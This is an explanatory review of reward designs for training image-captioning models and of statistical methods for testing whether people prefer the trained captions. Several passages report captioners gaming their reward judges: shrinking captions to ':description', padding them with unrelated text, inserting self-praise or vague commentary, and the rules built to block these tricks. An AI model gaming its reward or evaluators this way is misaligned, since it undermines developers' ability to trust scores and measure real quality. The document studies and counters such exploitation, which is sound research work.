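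Tang's team also had four models write the questions and removed any questions that added little variety, leaving about ten for each of 44,000 images. The table gives results for a two-billion-parameter captioner on charts (ChartQA) and on images containing text (OCRBench). "Answers" is accuracy on questions answered from the captions, and "truth" is the score for avoiding false statements.

| Reward used in training | Charts, answers | Charts, truth | Text images, answers | Text images, truth |
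|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding only correctness lowered accuracy on the text images by nearly ten points, presumably because the captioner stopped mentioning words it might misread. The combined reward improved all four numbers. But across all nine test sets, the truth score rose only from 70.2 to 70.6, so the correctness reward did more to prevent new errors than to remove old ones. With a limit of five statements, some errors in a caption of several paragraphs may also go unchecked.

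### A reference caption checked against the image

The judge in *VCap* sees the image, a reference caption and the new caption together. If the reference mentions something that the new caption leaves out, the judge treats it as a possible omission. If the two conflict, it treats the conflict as a possible error. It then looks at the image before counting either one, and where the reference turns out to be wrong, the image overrides it. The judge gives three scores from 0 to 10, which the program combines:

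R = 0.05 × correctness + 0.04 × completeness + 0.01 × text quality

Scores of 8, 6 and 9 give a reward of 0.73. The judge is instructed to mark down self-praise such as "all elements have been described", which a captioner could otherwise use to raise its score.

Lu and colleagues argue that the references needn't be very good. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference mentions m of them at random, and the judge catches an error only when the reference covers the same fact. The probability that every error in the new caption escapes is

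(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with one factor for each error

If a caption gets two of 20 facts wrong and the reference covers five of the 20, the probability that the reference covers neither error is 15/20 × 14/19 = 0.55. If the reference covers ten, the probability is 0.24. A less detailed reference misses more errors, but a caption with fewer errors still scores better on average, so the best possible caption stays the same. Training a captioner to imitate the reference would instead limit it to the reference's quality. The team therefore used captions from the untrained captioner as its first references, and captions from the trained one for a second run.

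The assumption that the reference covers facts at random is weak, because a captioner and an earlier version of itself tend to describe the same objects and misidentify the same ones. If both call a plum tree a cherry tree, no conflict between the captions prompts the judge to look more closely. The judge is instructed to look for objects that aren't in the image, so it may still catch some of these errors.

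The team's experiments suggest that the image matters less than the design implies, and that most of the useful signal came from comparing one machine-written caption with another. On CapMAS, a benchmark of accuracy and coverage, the starting model averaged 77.9 and the trained one 81.5. Training without the reference erased the gain, with a score of 77.7, while removing the image instead still gave 81.0. On a second benchmark, DecapBench, removing the image reduced the 4.2-point gain by 1.7 points.

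### Captions that are too short, too long or too vague

Xing and colleagues also trained two captioners on scores from judges that rated the whole caption without using questions. One judge was UnifiedReward, a reward model whose training data included many short captions from text-to-image datasets. Captions shrank during training until the captioner wrote only ":description", and its average accuracy on the eleven benchmarks fell to 38.4%. The other judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave long captions higher scores, so the captioner padded its captions with passages unrelated to the image. Its accuracy was 42.5%, better than the starting model's but well below the 48.3% from training with question answering.

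They conclude that such judges are fundamentally unreliable, but testing two judges of about three billion parameters can't establish that. Still, the *VCap* result without a reference also suggests that they are unreliable. When a judge is given only a general request to score a caption, the captioner can learn little from the score and has many ways to exploit it.

More specific rewards have their own loopholes. *BalCapRL*, from Ye's team at Apple, uses three such rewards. The first is precision, the share of a caption's statements that are true, which a captioner can raise by saying less. The second is recall, the share of a reference caption's statements that the caption covers, which a captioner can raise by saying more. The third is a language score for clarity, fluency and coherence.

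One of the method's three safeguards counts a statement towards precision only if a person could point to the thing it describes. Another sets the language score to zero when a caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

The third changes how GRPO combines the rewards. GRPO ordinarily sums them before comparing captions, so a caption with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 gets the same total as one with 0.7 for both. Ye and colleagues first divide each reward by its standard deviation across the captions of the same image. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for precision and 0.2 for recall, the first caption is two standard deviations better in precision and only one worse in recall, so it scores higher when the rewards have equal weights.

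They then removed parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the captioner. DCScore checks a caption's individual facts. The CapArena score comes from a machine judge and is above zero if a captioner wins more comparisons with fixed rivals than it loses.

| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena, machine-judged | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
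| Full method, equal weights | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without the length rule | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Without the language score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without the pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Rewards summed before comparison | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |

Without the length rule, training made captions shorter. An upper limit alone didn't help, since captions still averaged only 80. The lower limit stopped the shrinking. Allowing captions up to three times the reference's length raised the average to 313 and lowered the CapArena score to −62.7, although scores on the two content tests improved slightly.

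Without the pointing rule, the captioner filled its text with commentary. Its description of three stone blocks included "evokes a sense of calm and tranquility", which a judge can hardly call false but which doesn't describe the stones. This variant had the worst scores in the table for both questions and contests.

*Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, from October 2026, looks at where in a caption such sentences appear. A language model breaks a human reference into a checklist of claims. A judge marks each claim as supported, contradicted or missing in the new caption and quotes the relevant passage, which shows which quarter of the caption it falls in. Sentences that match no claim count as generic.

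In captions by six models, the share of contradicted content was on average 10 percentage points higher in the middle two quarters than in the first. Generic content rose from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last. The captioners seem to start with the obvious objects, invent details in the middle and end with vague remarks about the atmosphere. "Generic" also includes true details that the reference writer left out, so the 28% may be too high.

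The reward built on this checklist has four parts:

- A supported claim earns 1 and a contradicted one loses 0.5, while a missing claim counts as 0. The program takes a weighted average over the checklist.
- Supported claims about fine details or interactions earn a bonus if they appear in the middle half of the caption.
- Generic sentences in the last quarter bring a penalty of up to 0.2.
- Captions over a length budget lose 0.05 × log(1 + the excess in characters). The budget is 512 characters plus 100 for each claim on the checklist.

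For a checklist of 20 equally weighted claims, a caption that supports 12 and contradicts two gets (12 − 1)/20 = 0.55 from the first part. Each further supported claim adds 0.05. The budget is 2,512 characters, and exceeding it by 100 lowers the score by 0.23, more than four extra supported claims would add. Another 900 characters lower it by only 0.11 more, so the penalty does little to discourage adding text to a caption that is already far too long.

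Training Qwen3-VL-4B on this reward reduced contradicted sentences from 42% to 35% in the middle half and from 30% to 24% in the last quarter. Generic sentences in the last quarter fell from 41% to 33%. The researchers also tried a simpler reward that gave steadily more weight to later claims. With that reward, 31% of sentences in the last quarter were generic, but 29% were contradicted, as the captioner replaced vague remarks with invented details.

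This judge compares the caption with the checklist, without access to the image. It also would not penalize the imaginary dog under the fruit stall unless the reference had described what was there.

### Useful captions and preferred captions

A caption that answers many questions can still be tiring to read. CapRL raised the CaptionQA score by 12.6 points, but in contests run by Ye's team it scored 16.6 points lower than its starting model, with captions three times as long. In similar contests that Tang's team set up differently, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, CapRL beat its starting model by 17.6 to −6.9. Two machine judges can therefore disagree about whether training made captions better or worse, and only people can settle which is right.

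The main results for CapRL, CCCaption and BalCapRL come from automatic tests and machine judges, but Lu and colleagues had in-house annotators rank captions by five systems for 500 images. A model first listed possible omissions and errors in the captions, and the annotators checked the list against the images before ranking the captions.

| Captioner | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors | Mean rank (1 is best) | Average words |
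|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCap, 8 billion parameters | 4,137 | 494 | 2.27 | 1,511 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6,964 | 576 | 2.81 | 446 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 4,289 | 442 | 2.85 | 497 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9,749 | 593 | 3.47 | 351 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7,997 | 996 | 3.58 | 372 |

The trained captioner ranked first and made very few errors for its length, which is good evidence of factual quality in a small model. But the annotators judged accuracy, completeness and detail, and their instructions excluded mood and style, so the ranking doesn't show that people would want to read a 1,511-word caption. The five models compared didn't include the captioner before training, so the test can't show how much of the quality came from the reward.

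The count of omissions also favours long captions. Each system's caption served as a reference for the others, so the many details in the longest caption could count as omissions for the other systems but not for the one that wrote it. Text quality makes up only a tenth of the trained model's reward, and in one published example the model describes a tree as "turning a mundane scene into something quietly poetic".

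The most striking preference result in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, 133 wins to 6 over the starting model, excluding ties, came from a machine judge. The paper also includes a human preference study, which it presents as descriptive evidence. The raters were unpaid volunteers whom the researchers knew personally.

Rules against exploitation can also remove details readers want. Under the pointing rule in *BalCapRL*, the judge rejects "happy" and "family" because nobody can point to either in a picture. A person who can't see a photograph may care more that it shows a happy family than what colour the wall is. For evaluation, Ye's team used a looser rule that accepts conclusions with visible support, such as "bride" for someone in a wedding dress. That rule would probably also be better for training models that write for human readers.

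Length and dull prose matter little when captions are meant for training other models rather than for people to read. Xing's team wanted captions for training vision-language models, and the question-based reward did well for that purpose. When they used their captioner to rewrite the captions of two existing datasets and kept the images the same, models trained on the new captions averaged 2.0 and 2.8 points higher over twelve benchmarks.

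For captions that people will read, a developer could still let machine judges score every sample and use human comparisons to set the balance between the rewards. When Ye and colleagues reduced the weight on precision from 0.3 to 0.1, the machine-judged CapArena score improved from −12.0 to −3.8, while DCScore fell from 52.0 to 50.8. They chose the weights using benchmark results. A few hundred human comparisons between captioners trained with different weights would show which captioner readers prefer, at a tiny fraction of the cost of rating every caption.

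## Testing whether people prefer the trained model

A captioner's reward usually rises during training whether or not its captions improve, so developers have to ask people to compare captions from the trained and original models. A few hundred comparisons are enough to detect a strong preference, but detecting a slight one takes closer to a thousand.

### Why the training reward can't be the final measure

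A reward model's score for a caption is partly quality and partly error. If the two vary independently and by the same amount across captions, and a program samples 16 captions of a photograph and keeps the one with the highest reward, then on average half of the gain in reward is error. Training has a similar effect. On ordinary AudioCaps clips, for instance, the reward model used by Hegde and colleagues favoured the trained captioner, while people slightly favoured the original.

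A different machine judge is a better check, but it may share the reward model's weaknesses, such as a preference for long captions. *RubiCap* (2026) evaluates a trained captioner with several families of metrics so that the result doesn't depend on one judge. This helps only if the metrics make different mistakes.

### Setting up the comparison

The test images should be new to both the captioner and the reward model, and they should be chosen at random. *ProCap* (2026), a study of video captioning, sampled 100 clips at random within duration bands. The researchers registered this procedure before collecting any judgements, so they couldn't pick clips that suited their method. They had already removed clips that showed too little to describe, so the results don't cover those.

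The raters shouldn't be the people who supplied the training judgements. Those people may prefer the captioner because it has learned their group's tastes. The 110 participants in *ProCap* saw captions under neutral labels, in an order randomised separately for each person.

Correctness, informativeness and fluency need separate questions, because a single question can hide a trade-off. Sharma and colleagues asked which caption "has fewer mistakes", which has better language, and which gives more useful information to someone who can't see the image. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to describe artworks, using a reward that checks a description against an expert's. On a scale from −2 to 2, raters scored it 0.14 better overall than a likelihood-trained model, 0.43 better on missing details, but 0.24 worse on mistakes. With only 40 pairs, these numbers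 are rough, but a developer whose model describes images for blind readers would want to know about the extra mistakes.

The instructions should also stop raters from counting the same error twice. If a description called a woman a man, Ananthram's annotators counted a mistake, then mentally corrected it before looking for omissions.

Developers should decide how to count ties before seeing the results. With 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, the win rate is 57% if they leave ties out and 55% if they count each tie as half a win. Leaving ties out makes a rare preference look common. For example, 12 wins, 8 losses and 80 ties give a win rate of 60%.

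Including some pairs with a known answer also helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference to find. With captions, raters' choices between two such samples should split about evenly. Adding an obvious error to one caption in other pairs shows whether raters are paying attention.

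### Checking other abilities

Training that improves captions can damage other abilities, as some online DPO runs did with language models. Developers should therefore ask the original and trained models the same questions, for instance about objects or printed text in images.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question rather than comparing two averages. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions with about 70% accuracy. The trained model gets 45 right that the original got wrong, and 55 wrong that the original got right. Its accuracy has fallen by one point, with a 95% interval from a three-point fall to a one-point gain. Treating the two scores as unrelated would widen that interval to between a five-point fall and a three-point gain.

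Neither interval proves that the ability is intact. The developer should decide in advance how large a fall is acceptable. If the limit is two points, this test needs more questions.

### How many comparisons are enough

For n independent comparisons without ties, a win rate p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. To plan a test, a developer also needs its power, which is the probability of detecting a real preference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of comparisons is about

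n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

Comparisons took an average of 142 seconds each in the study by Cheng and colleagues. At that rate, 780 comparisons take about 31 hours. If raters call 30% of pairs ties and the developer excludes the ties, the test needs about 1,100 pairs. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can do similar calculations.

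Several votes on the same pair of captions aren't independent, because an unusually easy or hard image affects them all. Miller's analysis of repeated answers from a model also applies to repeated votes. If the true share of people who prefer the new caption is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across images, five votes on each of 100 images are as precise as about 214 independent votes, while one vote on each of 500 images is as precise as 500 independent votes. It is therefore better to collect votes on more images than to collect more votes per image, except for a small set that several people judge so the developer can measure agreement.

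In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, five volunteers each picked the best of three captions for 100 images, and the trained captioner won 389 of the 500 votes, or 77.8%. The confidence interval is 74% to 81% if all 500 votes are treated as independent, and 70% to 86% if the sample size is taken to be the 100 images. Both intervals are far above the one-third expected by chance, so these five raters clearly preferred the trained captioner. If the result were closer, the conclusion could depend on which sample size is right.

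Ignoring this kind of grouping is a common error. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

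A simple way to handle repeated votes is to resample whole images, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* A program draws images at random with replacement, keeps all the votes on each one, and recalculates the win rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval still reflects only the raters who took part, so votes from five people with similar tastes can produce a narrow interval around an unrepresentative win rate.

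Asking several questions also increases the risk of a false alarm. With three independent questions and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 14%. Holm's procedure brings this back to 5% by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 1.7%, the next below 2.5% and the largest below 5%.

### Two captioning results rechecked

In the image-captioning study, Sharma's team also scored each captioner by the share of its captions that a majority of raters called good. The off-policy captioner scored 69.7% and the likelihood-trained baseline 66.3%, with printed margins of 1.46 and 1.49 points. For 1,000 captions, one standard error at the baseline's score is √(0.663 × 0.337 / 1000), or 1.49 points, so the printed margins are standard errors, about half as wide as 95% margins. Treating the two sets of captions as independent samples gives the 3.4-point gain a 95% interval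 from −0.7 to +7.5 points, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

Because both captioners described the same images, a paired analysis would probably be more precise. The gain would be statistically significant if the correlation between the two sets of verdicts were above about 0.3, but the paper doesn't report the correlation.

The average score has the opposite problem. Its margins of about 0.6 points match one standard error for 6,000 independent ratings, but each of 1,000 captions was rated six times, so the ratings may not be independent. If two people's ratings of the same caption have a correlation of 0.25, the standard error is 1.5 times as large. The 2.19-point gain is then 1.7 standard errors when the samples are treated as unpaired, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96.

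The side-by-side result is much stronger. The off-policy captioner gained 7.45 points for informativeness, with a margin of 1.06. If this margin is also one standard error, calculated as if the three raters were independent, and they in fact always agreed, the true standard error would be 1.84. The gain would still be four times as large. Under the same assumptions, the gains in correctness and fluency are 4.3 and 3.1 standard errors. So there is good evidence that people preferred these captions, but only weak evidence that more of them were "good".

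In the audio study, the trained captioner had a 53.93% win rate on 250 hard AudioCaps clips. Counting each clip once and ignoring ties, the 95% interval is roughly 48% to 60%, so the result is compatible with no preference. If all four annotators judged every clip, counting each vote separately would narrow the interval to 51% to 57% and wrongly suggest a clear win.

Choosing the hard clips by their low automatic scores also favoured the trained captioner, because the scores were apparently those of the original model's captions. On clips chosen because one captioner did badly, another of equal overall quality will tend to look better. Weighting the hard and ordinary clips by how many there are of each gives a win rate of 49.5% on the whole AudioCaps test set.

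### CapArena

Cheng's team built CapArena to find out how well current models write detailed captions and whether automatic scores can replace people. The annotators were graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors. The team first tried having them score captions from 1 to 5, but agreement was low, so it had them compare captions instead.

Annotators judged how precise and informative each caption was, and they penalised invented objects heavily. They were told not to reward length for its own sake and to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired person. They could also record a tie.

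The program more often chose pairs of models whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking. It fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one strength for each captioning model and one for the human writers. Resampling the votes 1,000 times then gave an interval around each rank. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched or surpassed the human captions.

The team then replaced the human votes with automatic ones:

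| Judge | Agreement with people, all pairs | Easiest pairs | Hardest pairs | Correlation with the human ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 68.3% | 81.0% | 62.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 74.0% | 55.7% | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o with a human reference | 62.7% | 73.3% | 56.0% | 0.943 |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 67.2% | 52.1% | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 0.785 |
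| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 68.7% | 46.0% | 0.890 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | 26.6% | 35.5% | −0.574 |

The easiest pairs came from models far apart in the ranking, and the hardest came from models close together. VDC-Score turns the reference into questions and uses a language model to check the answers found in the caption. CLIPScore measures the similarity between representations of the image and the text. Ties count as a third answer, which lowers all the percentages.

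METEOR matched people's preferences on more pairs than VDC-Score did, but ranked the models less accurately, because random errors mostly cancel over hundreds of comparisons and a bias towards one model's style doesn't. Cheng and colleagues measured this bias as the difference between a model's win rate when judged automatically and when judged by people. The difference averaged 4.4 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 8.2 with METEOR.

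Even GPT-4o's bias is nearly as large as the difference between a 50% and a 55% win rate. Ten thousand machine judgements would give a confidence interval of about one point on either side, but bias could shift the whole interval by four points. Some of the bias may cancel when the judge compares a captioner with its earlier version, although training can also change the features that the judge favours.

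The team also released an automatic test, CapArena-Auto, in which GPT-4o compares a model's captions with those of three fixed rivals on 600 images. It costs $4 per model, and its ranking correlates with the human ranking at 0.943. It is therefore useful for comparing models that differ widely in quality. But training often produces a smaller difference, more like that in the hardest pairs, on which GPT-4o agreed with people only 56% of the time.

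### Newer tests of caption judges

*VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) collected 32,246 ratings of long captions from 1,020 people, covering descriptiveness, relevance and fluency. Relevance means the absence of errors such as a wrong object or colour. The paper measured agreement with these ratings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, multiplied here by 100. On one of two test sets, GPT-4o's agreement was 44 for descriptiveness, close to the human level of 49, but only 37 for relevance, where the human level was 53. The paper's own metric, trained on ratings from the same collection, reached 52 for relevance.

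Ananthram's team found a different weakness when art history students compared descriptions of artworks. GPT-5, given an expert's description but not the image, matched 62.5% of the students' verdicts on mistakes and 53.2% on omissions. The team's metric, PoSh, matched 60.7% and 62.7%. Longer descriptions usually won in CapArena, but here they tended to be slightly worse overall. A judge's bias towards length could therefore do little harm in CapArena but produce misleading results here.

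Machine judges can also change without notice. *CaptionQA* (2025) warns that scores from commercial models depend on the prompt and the provider's updates. Developers should use the same prompt and model version for every captioner they compare.

Metrics trained on human ratings can also score misleadingly well when their training data includes ratings from the test. In a November 2026 audit of three collections of ratings of mostly short captions, Zhang and colleagues found that one training set contained 68% of another collection's test ratings. A metric called Pearl, trained on that set, would have ranked first on the test. After retraining without the duplicates, it ranked twelfth.

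Much of the apparent agreement with people also came from the easy task of separating captions with the lowest human score from all the others. This accounted for about 70% of the correlation for the best metric on that test, and most of the lowest-scored captions obviously didn't match the image. A developer comparing two competent captioners needs a judge that can rank acceptable captions, so Zhang's team reports that ability separately. Open vision-language models that had never trained on these ratings were the best at ranking acceptable captions on two of the three collections when they also saw human references.

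Such a judge is useful for narrowing ten trained versions down to two. People should then compare those two with the original captioner on images that weren't used to choose them, because the finalists will have done well partly by luck.
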